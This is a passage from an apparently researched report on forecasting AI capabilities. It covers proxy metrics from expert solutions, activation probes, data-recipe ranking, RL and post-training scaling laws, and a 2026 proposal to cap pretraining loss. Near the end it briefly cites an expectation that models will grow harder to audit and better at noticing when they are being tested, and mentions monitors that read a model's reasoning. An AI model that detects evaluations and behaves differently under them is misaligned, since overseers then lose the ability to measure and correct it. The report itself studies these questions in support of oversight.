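NeuNeu also beat the other methods on a dataset left out of its training, on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, and on a hybrid OLMo model that isn't a pure transformer. When 13 of the 66 tasks were left out of training, NeuNeu's error on those 13 was slightly lower than before, and lower than that of logistic curves fitted to the same tasks. It still needs early scores from the current run on any new task, so it can't forecast performance on a task the checkpoints haven't been tested on.

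### Predicting an expert's solution

Early scores are of little use while they are all at chance. Patel and colleagues therefore give the model a worked solution by a human expert or a stronger model, and measure how well it predicts each token. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still assign a high probability to the right next step. The measurement takes little compute because the model only processes an existing solution instead of generating one.

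They compute ten statistics at each token. Suppose the expert's next token is third on the model's list, with a probability of 10%. The cross-entropy is then 2.30 nats, the top-1 accuracy is 0, the top-5 accuracy is 1 and the reciprocal rank is 1/3. They average each statistic over the last 1,000 tokens of the solution:

$$\Phi = \frac{\sum_t w_t\, m_t}{\sum_t w_t}$$

Here $m_t$ is the statistic at token $t$ and $w_t$ is its weight. There are eight ways to set the weights. One emphasises rare tokens, and another places where the model is uncertain. Ten statistics and eight weightings give 80 "proxy metrics".

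The idea builds on *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025), which weights each token's loss by a frontier model's confidence in that token, so that formatting counts for less than reasoning. In the paper's experiments, a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on competition math problems was noisy and trended downwards during training, while its loss on written solutions improved smoothly. This measure requires the frontier model's probabilities, whereas the proxy metrics require only its text. It also compares models from different families poorly. When Patel and colleagues ranked 18 models on hard reasoning tests, it had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual scores. A weighted combination of the proxy metrics reached 0.81 on tests not used to choose the weights.

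For forecasts during training, Patel and colleagues used checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. They first tested whether the metrics themselves can be extrapolated, using the curve

$$f(t) = a - b\,t^{-c}$$

where $t$ is the training step and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fitted constants. They fitted it to checkpoints up to step 350,000 and predicted the value at about four times as much compute. For each of six hard reasoning tests, they chose the metric that extrapolated best within the observed checkpoints. The average error was 3% of the metric's range over training.

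They then tested how well a metric converts into accuracy, on ten easier multiple-choice tests. They fitted the conversion to the first 80,000 steps, about 6% of the run, and applied it to the checkpoint at step 1.4 million. The table shows the errors in percentage points:

| Test | Proxy metric | Loss on web text | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| BoolQ | 3.7 | 11.1 | 3.4 |
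| Social IQa | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| WinoGrande | 1.0 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 2.2 | 13.1 | 7.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.4 | 2.3 | 12.9 |
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| PIQA | 2.9 | 2.5 | 6.8 |
| Average | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The proxy metrics halved the average error but were best on only five of the ten tests. Patel and colleagues describe them as comparable to the best method on the other five, but the ARC-Easy and OpenBookQA results seem to contradict this. All the results come from one run, and with 80 metrics to choose from, some of the very small errors are probably luck.

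A forecaster at step 80,000 would also have to extrapolate the metric before converting it into accuracy. Patel and colleagues tested that extrapolation only on the six reasoning tests, and from a much later point in the run. A complete forecast would therefore probably do worse than the 2.4-point average.

### Probes that estimate the current score

*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (Liu, Lun and colleagues, 2026) predicts a model's task scores from its internal activity. The researchers had a checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B answer thousands of questions eight times each and recorded the share of correct answers for each question. They then trained a small transformer, the probe, to predict this share from the activity in each of the model's layers while it reads the question. With the probe, a developer can estimate a checkpoint's score by running the model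 on the questions, without waiting for it to write out answers.

The probe's accuracy was measured by AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher estimate to a question the model usually gets right than to one it usually gets wrong. Guessing scores 0.5. The probe averaged 0.79 over six tests of knowledge, math, reasoning and code, compared with 0.58 for a line fitted to the model's loss on each question. It did worst on MMLU, at 0.67. Testing a checkpoint took about 3 minutes instead of 47. Preparing the probe took 8.4 hours, so it saves time overall from about the twelfth checkpoint.

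Probes also work on checkpoints later than the one they were trained on. One trained at step 200,000 had an AUROC of 0.76 on that checkpoint and 0.75 on the last one, more than 1.2 million steps later. Liu and colleagues describe this as forecasting future performance, but the probe needs the later checkpoint's activity as input, which doesn't exist yet at step 200,000. A developer can therefore train a probe once and keep using it to measure new checkpoints with little compute, but the result doesn't show that the probe can predict their scores in advance.

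AUROC also measures only whether the probe puts the questions in the right order. If every estimate were 20 points too high, it would be the same. Liu and colleagues showed how much this matters by adding random noise to the weights of the checkpoint from step 800,000:

| Checkpoint | AUROC | Actual average score | Probe's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.79 | 49.8% | 51.6% |
| Some noise | 0.78 | 45.9% | 50.4% |
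| More noise | 0.76 | 29.2% | 45.6% |

The damaged model lost 20 points, but the probe's estimate fell by only 6. Estimates can also become less accurate during a normal run. For Apertus 8B, a probe trained at step 400,000 had a mean squared error of 0.080 on that checkpoint and 0.138 on the last one. A probe trained on the last checkpoint had an error of 0.109 on it, so about half of the increase came from using the older probe.

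A developer could make a forecast by extrapolating the probe's estimates from many checkpoints, perhaps with NeuNeu. Drift would then be a serious problem, because the extrapolation would extend it as if it were a trend in the model's ability. The developer could correct for the drift by running the full test on an occasional checkpoint.

### Why ranking runs is easier than predicting scores

Developers often need to know only which of several options is best. *DataDecide* tested how well small models predict this for training data. Magnusson and colleagues trained models in 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 data recipes, with 100 tokens per parameter. They then measured decision accuracy, the share of recipe pairs whose order at a small size matched their order at 1 billion parameters, averaged over three random seeds. Guessing would give 50%.

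Ranking recipes by the results of models with 150 million parameters put about 80% of the pairs of recipes in the right order, using roughly 2% of the compute of the large models. None of eight methods that fitted scaling laws to several model sizes did better with the same compute. Partly trained models were as useful for ranking as finished ones that had used equal compute, so a developer can compare recipes without completing the runs.

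The results varied widely between tests. ARC-Easy rankings were predictable with a hundred-thousandth of the compute, but BoolQ rankings were predictable only from checkpoints of the large runs themselves. On the programming tests HumanEval and MBPP, small models' accuracy was nearly useless for predicting rankings, but the probability they gave to correct solutions ranked about 80% of pairs correctly. Using probability instead of accuracy didn't help on math. Patel and colleagues later ranked more than 85% of pairs correctly on the average of ten tests, using their best proxy metric and a hundred-thousandth of the large models' compute.

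As in Bergsma and colleagues' search for training settings, errors that two forecasts share cancel out. If $y$ is a run's true score, $\hat{y}$ its predicted score and $e$ the error, then

$$\hat{y}_A - \hat{y}_B = (y_A - y_B) + (e_A - e_B).$$

A forecast puts two runs in the wrong order only if the difference between their errors is larger than the difference between their final scores. If the errors that the runs don't share are independent, with a standard deviation of 1 point each, a forecaster would correctly rank runs 2 points apart 92% of the time and runs half a point apart 64% of the time.

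A test is good for ranking recipes if their scores are widely spread compared with the noise. Magnusson and colleagues found that MMLU ranked recipes well because its scores varied little between seeds, and ARC-Easy did because the recipes' scores were far apart. Heineman and colleagues found a correlation of 0.79 between a test's signal-to-noise ratio in small models and its decision accuracy. Neither signal nor noise alone correlated with decision accuracy.

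The argument fails when the errors aren't shared. One recipe may improve faster with scale and overtake another, which a ranking at a single size can't predict. Recipes can also respond differently to the same settings. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 125-million-parameter model on two versions of a web dataset, one with stricter removal of duplicates. A slight increase in the learning rate changed which version was better.

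They recommend training the small models at a very low learning rate $\eta$. When $\eta$ is small, the effect of one update on held-out loss is nearly proportional to $\eta$ and depends on how well the training data match the held-out text. At larger rates, a term proportional to $\eta^2$ can reverse which of two datasets looks better. With the low rate, the small models' ranking of 23 recipes had a correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from 1-billion-parameter models whose settings had been tuned for each recipe. Magnusson and colleagues did not tune the settings for each recipe, so their 80% may be too optimistic for a company that does.

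NeuNeu also picked the better of two runs 76.6% of the time from the first 20% of training, compared with 63.7% for logistic curves. This ranking helps a developer decide which run to continue, but not whether a model needs extra safeguards, since both runs might be above the danger level or both below it.

### New abilities and new recipes

All these predictors learn from past runs and existing tests, and most of the cases used to check them were similar to those runs and tests. NeuNeu's 13 unseen tasks came from the same collection of classification tests as the other 53. Magnusson and colleagues' largest models had 1 billion parameters. Patel and colleagues have not tested their metrics on AI agents or extrapolated accuracy on hard reasoning tests.

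A new dangerous ability would be much harder to forecast. If every checkpoint so far has failed a test, NeuNeu's record of past scores is flat, and a probe has no correct answers to learn from. Expert solutions are more promising, because a model's predictions of them can improve while it still fails every problem. But a developer needs some checkpoints that succeed to turn that improvement into a success rate, and without them can't tell from the metric how close the model is to having the ability.

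A change of data recipe also causes problems. NeuNeu had no examples of a mid-training switch to new data, because each run in its training data used a single recipe throughout. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) shows how a rule learned from past runs can break even when the ability and its cause are well understood. The ability it studied was induction, in which a model continues a sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came next. Induction depends on an attention head that attends to the previous token, which forms before the ability appears.

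In 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seed, the head appeared about 975 steps before the ability, or about 15% of the run. This is a forecast, unlike a probe's estimate. A threshold on training loss was equally good at predicting the order in which the runs would gain the ability, but it gave only 50 steps' warning. The rule "975 steps after the head appears" also worked on a wider model and on a new artificial language, but halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the delay. Howe replaced the rule with a ratio. The ability appears at about 1.19 times the step at which the head does, and all five runs at a new learning rate fell within the range around this ratio.

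The warning sign also gave false alarms. In a language where looking at the previous token was useful in itself, the head formed in all ten models that Howe had prevented from learning induction. Also requiring an early improvement in copying removed these false alarms. For most dangerous abilities, nobody knows of an equivalent sign, and a company with a single large run has no comparison runs in which the ability never appears.

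A large company could retrain these predictors on its own unpublished runs, which resemble its next model more closely than public ones do. Similar runs also helped most when Zhao and colleagues had language models forecast loss curves. Retraining should improve forecasts on familiar tests, but it can't supply examples of an ability that none of the company's models has had.

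## Forecasting what post-training adds

Even a perfect forecast of the base model is not enough to predict the finished model's abilities, because fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (RL) and longer reasoning at inference time can all improve them without changing the pretraining loss.

Qi and colleagues give an example in EvoLM. They pretrained a 4-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens of web text and another 50 billion tokens of mostly math. The table shows its average score on MATH and a corrected version of GSM8K:

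| Post-training | One answer | Most common of 16 answers | At least one of 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 22.0% | 26.4% | 47.6% |
| Fine-tuning and RL | 27.8% | 34.8% | 58.4% |

All six scores come from the same base model. The last column matters when a user can easily check answers, for example by running a program to see if it works.

### The sigmoid curve for RL compute

An RL run has its own curve to extrapolate, with reward in place of loss. Early forecasts did poorly on the 150 RL runs in the Tea Leaves benchmark, but those runs used many different recipes. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for a recipe that scales predictably. They fitted

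$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

- $R(C)$ is the pass rate after compute $C$. $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start.
- $A$ is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches with unlimited RL compute.
- $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain.
- $B$ is the efficiency parameter. A larger $B$ makes the curve steeper.

Their longest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model on math problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. Every 100 steps, they had the model answer 1,000 held-out problems 16 times each. They fitted the curve to the results between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours and got a ceiling of 0.645. The rest of the run followed the curve closely. In three repeats of a shorter run, the fitted ceiling varied by at most 0.015, so they suggest an error margin of 0.02.

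A power law fitted to the same part of the long run gave a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean the model eventually solves every problem. Leaving out the first 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the power law's ceiling to 0.74, while the sigmoid's stayed at 0.645.

But the forecast was easier than it sounds. With the published constants ($B = 1.70$ and $C_{\text{mid}} = 10{,}909$ GPU-hours), the fitted curve reaches 93% of its eventual gain by the halfway point of the run and 98% by the end. The pass rate could rise by at most 3 points in the second half, so predicting no change would also have come close. A run with a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, was a slightly harder test. Khatri and colleagues fitted its curve up to 16,000 GPU-hours and predicted up to 45,000. Between those points, the curve rises by at most 6 points of pass rate. In both cases, they fitted the curve after most of the improvement had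 happened.

The curve is more useful for comparing recipes, because the run that leads early may have a lower ceiling. The last column below follows from the fitted constants:

| Run | Ceiling $A$ | $B$ | $C_{\text{mid}}$ (GPU-hours) | Share of total gain after 4,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model, standard settings | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 | 70% |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 | 12% |
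| 2,048 answers per step instead of 768 | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 | 15% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 | 48% |

Letting the model write longer answers raised its performance ceiling but slowed early progress. A developer who compared the first two runs after 4,000 GPU-hours would probably have dropped the one that ended up performing better.

The forecasts also require a stable recipe. One run with a recipe modelled on DeepSeek's became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours because the system cut off too many answers for exceeding the length limit. Khatri and colleagues found that training usually broke down once 10% to 15% of answers were cut off, so developers can use that share as a warning sign.

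An accurate forecast of reward can still predict ability poorly. The held-out problems came from the same collection as the training problems. In runs with small batches, the pass rate on the held-out problems kept rising after scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving.

### Forecasts from the first 30% of a run and from smaller models

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tried forecasting from an earlier point. They used RL to train Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on math problems, repeating each run three times. Their main law is

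$$\ln L = -k(N)\,\ln C + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

Here $L$ is the share of held-out problems that the model gets wrong, rather than its cross-entropy. $E(N)$ sets the height of the line for a model with $N$ parameters, and $k(N)$ is its slope, which approaches $K_{\max}$ as models grow. Fitting the base models up to 32 billion parameters gave $K_{\max} = 0.152$ and $N_0 = 17.4$ billion. With these values, doubling the RL compute removes about 3% of a 7-billion-parameter model's errors and 8% of a 72-billion-parameter model's. The slope predicted from the smaller models for the 72-billion-parameter model was close to the actual one.

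A straight line on logarithmic axes can't describe a run that levels off, so Tan and colleagues also tried an S-shaped law:

$$L = F(N) + \frac{\lambda(N)}{1 + (D/D_0(N))^{\beta}}$$

$D$ is the amount of RL data. $F(N)$ is the error rate that remains after unlimited RL, and it falls as models grow. $\lambda(N)$ is the most that RL can lower the error rate, and $D_0(N)$ is the amount of data that achieves half of that reduction.

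They fitted this law to the first 30% of each model's training steps, and the rest of each run stayed close to the fitted curve. They report an R² of 0.995 rather than an error in points, so the size of the misses is hard to tell. For comparison, the 72-billion-parameter model's error rate had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points between repeats.

In a separate test, they fitted the law's shared constants to models of up to 32 billion parameters and extended the law to the 72-billion-parameter model. The curve again matched well, but they had set $\lambda$ and $D_0$ using the large model's own run. The test therefore shows that the curve keeps its shape as models grow, not that small models can predict how much a large one will gain.

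These results all concern math, and the same training barely changed scores on code and science questions. Some of the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. A developer who forecasts the reward on math problems learns little about how the run will affect other abilities.

### Two laws that fit the same prefix

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared Khatri's sigmoid with a simpler law in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points:

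$$R(C) = R_0 + B\,\log(C/C_{\text{ref}})$$

Researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on math in one run and on math and code in another. They fitted a straight line and a sigmoid to the first 200 steps of each run, then continued training to step 350, which brought total compute to nearly twice that of the first 200 steps. The two fits were often almost indistinguishable over those first steps, each with an average R² above 0.99. After that, the math run stayed closer to the straight line, while the math-and-code run levelled off as the sigmoid had predicted.

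A forecaster at step 200 could not have known which law to use, because the early part of the run contained almost no information about the ceiling. The same is true of the floor of a loss curve. Cheng and colleagues also found that forecasts were reliable for math tests and for the average over all tests, but much less reliable for coding and planning.

### Predicting the result of RL from pretraining loss

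In the middle of pretraining, there is no reward curve to extrapolate. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested whether pretraining loss can predict the result of RL. They used chess, because small models can learn it and a program can check every move. They pretrained models on human games, fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then used RL on chess puzzles. From 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, they obtained

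$$R = f(L_{\text{pt}}) + g(N,T)\,\left(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where $R$ is the share of puzzles solved in one attempt, $L_{\text{pt}}$ is the pretraining loss, $T$ is the number of pretraining tokens and $C_{\text{RL}}$ is the RL compute. The function $f$ gives the score at a reference amount of RL compute, $C_{\text{ref}}$. The function $g$ gives the points gained from each tenfold increase.

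Models with lower pretraining loss tended to score higher after RL. The rank correlation had a magnitude of 0.93 at a reference RL compute of 10¹⁶ floating-point operations and 0.99 at 10²⁰. Pretraining loss predicted the score after a lot of RL better than it predicted the score before any RL.

Models that had seen more pretraining tokens also improved faster during RL, with a correlation of 0.84 between $g$ and the logarithm of $T$. A developer who assumes that RL will add as many points to the next model as it did to the last will therefore tend to underestimate the gain, at least on tests where scores are still well below their maximum.

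Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model. They took 14 checkpoints from one run, between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens, cooled each one down, and gave each the same fine-tuning and RL on math. A developer could do this during a large run and extrapolate the post-RL scores instead of the base model's scores. Doing so takes more compute than testing the raw checkpoints, and the forecast holds only for the post-training recipe used in the trial.

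Pretraining loss can't fully explain what post-training adds, because RL rewards only answers that the model produces. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and RL samples 16 answers, the chance that any of them is correct is about 0.16%, so there is usually nothing to reinforce. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) defines a base model's coverage as the probability it gives to good answers. The paper argues that coverage determines whether post-training can succeed, and that cross-entropy can be a poor predictor of it.

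A developer can estimate coverage by giving a checkpoint many attempts at each problem, but RL can exceed that estimate. On BoxNet, a task the base model rarely solved, Cheng and colleagues' math training raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts. More often, and especially on math tests, RL raised the one-attempt score but reduced the share of problems the model could solve in 1,024 attempts.

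### When longer pretraining makes fine-tuning worse

A lower pretraining loss can also lead to a worse finished model. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B on conversations. The base model kept improving until its run ended at 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, however, the final checkpoint did about 3% worse than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and 2% worse on the ARC science questions. Overall, it was about as good as a fine-tuned checkpoint from 1.5 trillion tokens.

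Springer and colleagues attribute this to growing sensitivity to changes in the weights. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of small models, the damage increased with the amount of pretraining. The loss after adding noise fell at first, because the base model improved faster than the damage grew, and then rose once the damage grew faster. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect.

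They also derived the turning point for a simple linear network that learns features one at a time, from strongest to weakest. With $d$ the width of the network and $\gamma^2$ the variance of the noise, learning a feature of strength $\sigma_n$ changes the loss after noise by at least

$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n)\,\sigma_n$$

Once the remaining features are weaker than $2d\gamma^2$, this is positive, and further pretraining does more harm than good. Larger changes to the weights make the turning point come earlier. A lower learning rate in fine-tuning delays it, but the model may learn the new task less well.

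The OLMo-1B checkpoints came from different points in one learning-rate schedule, which could have affected the comparison. Springer and colleagues therefore trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters with complete schedules, and some fine-tuning tasks still showed the decline.

It is unclear how much this matters for large models. OLMo-1B had seen thousands of tokens per parameter, and 7-billion-parameter models showed no decline at up to 3 trillion tokens, about 430 per parameter. But Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, about 1,900 per parameter, so some widely used models are much closer to the range where the problem appeared.

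Qi and colleagues saw a milder decline much earlier in pretraining, and it persisted after RL. In their 1-billion-parameter models, math scores after fine-tuning and RL improved little beyond 80 billion tokens of pretraining, and several scores on tasks outside math fell beyond 160 billion. Shen and colleagues' language model was still improving at 200 billion tokens, perhaps because its pretraining text was mostly math. A trial on early checkpoints would not reveal a decline that starts later in the run.

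### The best score for a given amount of pretraining

A forecaster who doesn't know which post-training recipe a developer or user will choose can still estimate how good the result could be. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, using about 5,000 existing evaluations of open models and more than 2,000 new ones. To find the score that 98% of post-trained models stay below at each amount of pretraining compute, they fitted an S-curve in the logarithm of compute, with a penalty 49 times as large for a model above the curve as for one equally far below it.

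At 10²⁴ floating-point operations of pretraining, the curves give these scores:

| Test | Attainable score |
|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83% |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 56% |
| MATH, hardest level | 54% |
| MuSR (long reasoning puzzles) | 54% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42% |

How much post-training adds depends on the test. Base models were already close to the curve on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH and IFEval. A forecast of the base model therefore predicts the finished model's knowledge much better than its reasoning or instruction following.

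Zhang and colleagues tested whether the curves hold over time by fitting them to models from one period and checking them against models from the next three months. On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the share of new models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH, too many new models scored above the curve. Results were mostly similar for newer models released up to March 2026. However, the average gap from 98% across all six benchmarks was 2.2 points for the S-curve and 3.6 for a constant that ignored compute, so the S-curve's small error is weaker evidence for the role of compute than it seems.

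They also estimated how the attainable score of a 13-billion-parameter model changed between the earliest and latest models in their data. On the hardest MATH problems, it rose from 3% to 94%, and on MMLU-Pro from 15% to 52%. Newer models of the same size were often pretrained on more data, so post-training doesn't account for all of the increase. Still, a developer who had used the early models to set an upper limit on math ability would have set it far too low.

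For safety, an upper limit is more relevant than an average, since someone with the weights can try many post-training recipes. But these limits reflect only the methods that people had already applied to public models. A new method can raise them, and no measurement from pretraining would predict the increase.

### How fast models improve at the same perplexity

In November 2026, Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how quickly such changes add up. The study covers 19 open-weight reasoning models, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured the perplexity of each one's base model on text newer than any of their training data, corrected for differences between tokenizers, and fitted

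$$\text{ECI} = a + b\,L + c\,t$$

Here ECI is the finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. $L$ is the base model's log-perplexity, $t$ is the finished model's release date in years, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fitted constants. The fit has an R² of 0.90.

The estimate of $c$ was 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. A finished model should therefore score about 7 points higher than one released a year earlier from a base model with the same perplexity. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress at fixed perplexity was 52% as fast, with an interval of 35% to 75%. The result barely changed when Ivanov measured perplexity on web text, code or a mixture of other sources.

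A mapping from loss to finished ability therefore goes out of date. If it is based on models released a year earlier, its predictions will be about 7 points too low even if the loss forecast is perfect. That error equals roughly half a year of progress at the open-weight frontier.

The release date stands in for everything other than perplexity that changed over time, including better RL, longer reasoning and training data closer to the benchmarks. The regression can't separate the effects of these changes. It also uses only 19 models, and restricting it to one company's models changed the estimate more than other checks did, although 52% stayed within the error bars.

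Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading closed models. The figure might change if companies limited perplexity, as OpenAI has proposed, because they would then put more effort into post-training and longer reasoning. A company could fit the same regression to its own models, knowing how much RL each one received, but it would have even fewer models to work with.

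## Pretraining loss as a safety measure at AI companies

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a record of their models' pretraining loss, which let outsiders compare the losses of leading models with what those models could do. OpenAI's chief scientist also proposed that companies agree not to train models below a certain loss until they had better ways to monitor them.

### OpenAI's losses and the proposed limits

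In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki argues that most AI techniques only harness the intelligence a model gains from learning to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large amount of text. If so, the base model's loss is the natural measure of progress. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development* that Pachocki also favors this measure because benchmarks quickly lose their usefulness as models improve.

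OpenAI measured 13 base models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on a fixed set of code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values, and Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, describes some of the abilities that came with them:

| Model or level | Log-perplexity (nats per token) | Perplexity | Abilities linked to it |
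|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful chain-of-thought reasoning |
| Newer models | Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Expert-level cybersecurity |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Not yet reached | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Unknown |

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central paragraph of Pachocki's proposal. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" in the window from 0.68 to 0.70, but writes that he doesn't know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them yet. He also expects models to become harder to audit and better at noticing that they are being tested. He therefore wants companies to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they would not cross until they had reached a concrete safety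 milestone. One example is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

Pachocki does not say where the first limit should be, and Abu-Fadel points out that nobody has said who would check compliance. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised the post, but his praise does not make the proposal company policy.

Pachocki names four difficulties, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list:

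- It is hard to compare losses between companies.
- A loss value is not connected to any test result that would tell a company what to do.
- Loss doesn't reflect progress made outside pretraining.
- Nobody knows the floor that the loss is approaching.

The floor affects how much compute it takes to reach the next window. Suppose that the part of the loss above the floor falls as compute to the power −0.15, as in the earlier illustration. If the floor on OpenAI's code is 0.5, going from 0.76 to 0.70 takes about 6 times as much compute. If the floor is 0.6, it takes about 23 times as much. Better training methods would reduce both figures, but a forecaster who doesn't know the floor can't tell whether reaching 0.70 requires a modest increase in compute or a huge one.

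When comparing loss between companies, differences in tokenization and test sets are easier to correct for than differences in training data. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token and makes them look closer to any fixed loss limit. Several OpenAI employees replied that this is easy to adjust for, and they are right, since measuring loss in bits per byte corrects for it. Larsen and colleagues of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think a third party could also make a shared test set without much trouble. But the companies train on different data, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that changing the training data shifts the whole relationship between general loss and test results. Two companies could therefore stop training at the same loss and have models with quite different abilities.

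### The faster fall in 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's data. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left an unreleased internal model out of the fit. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR now gives a range of four to ten times for the speedup, depending on how it fits the trend.

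An acceleration is surprising. Under a scaling law, if compute grows by the same factor every year and nothing else changes, the loss falls by less each year as it approaches its floor. Unless the measurement is flawed, OpenAI must have increased its compute much faster than before, improved its methods, or both.

The forecast depends heavily on the choice of trend. OpenAI would get from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months at the 2026 pace, but would take nearly three years at the earlier pace.

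The earlier pace of 0.022 nats per year describes the data poorly. The data look more like one large drop followed by a long stall than a steady decline. Loss fell by about 0.08 nats from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which is more than it would fall in another three years at that pace. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, although almost three years separated them.

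In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers an explanation based on that stall, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then applied two years of ordinary research at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model codenamed Spud in much the same way, and Spud dates from around March 2026, close to METR's breakpoint. gw also thinks that OpenAI had spare computing power by then. From the labels on OpenAI's chart, gw guesses that five to six months separate Spud from the base model of GPT-6.2 Astra. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, so this would have left enough time for one or more bigger runs, possibly overlapping. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the leading explanation and criticises METR for omitting it.

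If gw is right about the backlog, the steep part of the curve should flatten once the backlog is used up, and a forecast that extends the steep part would predict the 0.70 model too early. Pachocki's post allows for the possibility that another rush of pretraining advances arrives as soon as 2027. The loss data for 2026 can't be used to distinguish between these views, because both predict a steep fall up to now.

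Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart doesn't correct for a change of tokenizer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, and OpenAI switched to o200k with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer's tokens were 10% longer on this code (an invented number), a model that predicted the code exactly as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 1.00 instead of 0.91. The chart would then understate the progress between GPT-4 and later models by 0.09 nats. Correcting for that would more than double the average pace of progress before 2026 and cut the acceleration from seven times to roughly three. Some acceleration would remain because OpenAI switched tokenizers long before the fall in loss in 2026.

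OpenAI also acknowledges that its held-out set is small. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. Sampling error is probably not the main problem. Every model predicted the same code, so much of the error from an unusually easy or hard sample cancels when one model's loss is subtracted from another's. The restriction to code is a more serious concern. Raschka lists the share of code in the training mix among the things companies still have to work out. If OpenAI trained its 2026 models on more code, their loss on code would fall faster than their loss on other text, and the chart would exaggerate their general improvement.

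Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute instead of dates. That chart would help a forecaster much more. If the 13 models fell on one scaling law, OpenAI could have predicted the 2026 losses from the size of the planned runs. If the newer models fell below it, better methods or data must explain the difference, and a fit to the older models would have predicted losses that were too high.

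### Why capability indices show no matching break

Two broad measures of what finished models can do, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's own capability index, did not start rising faster in February 2026. If loss determined those abilities, they should also have started to improve faster then.

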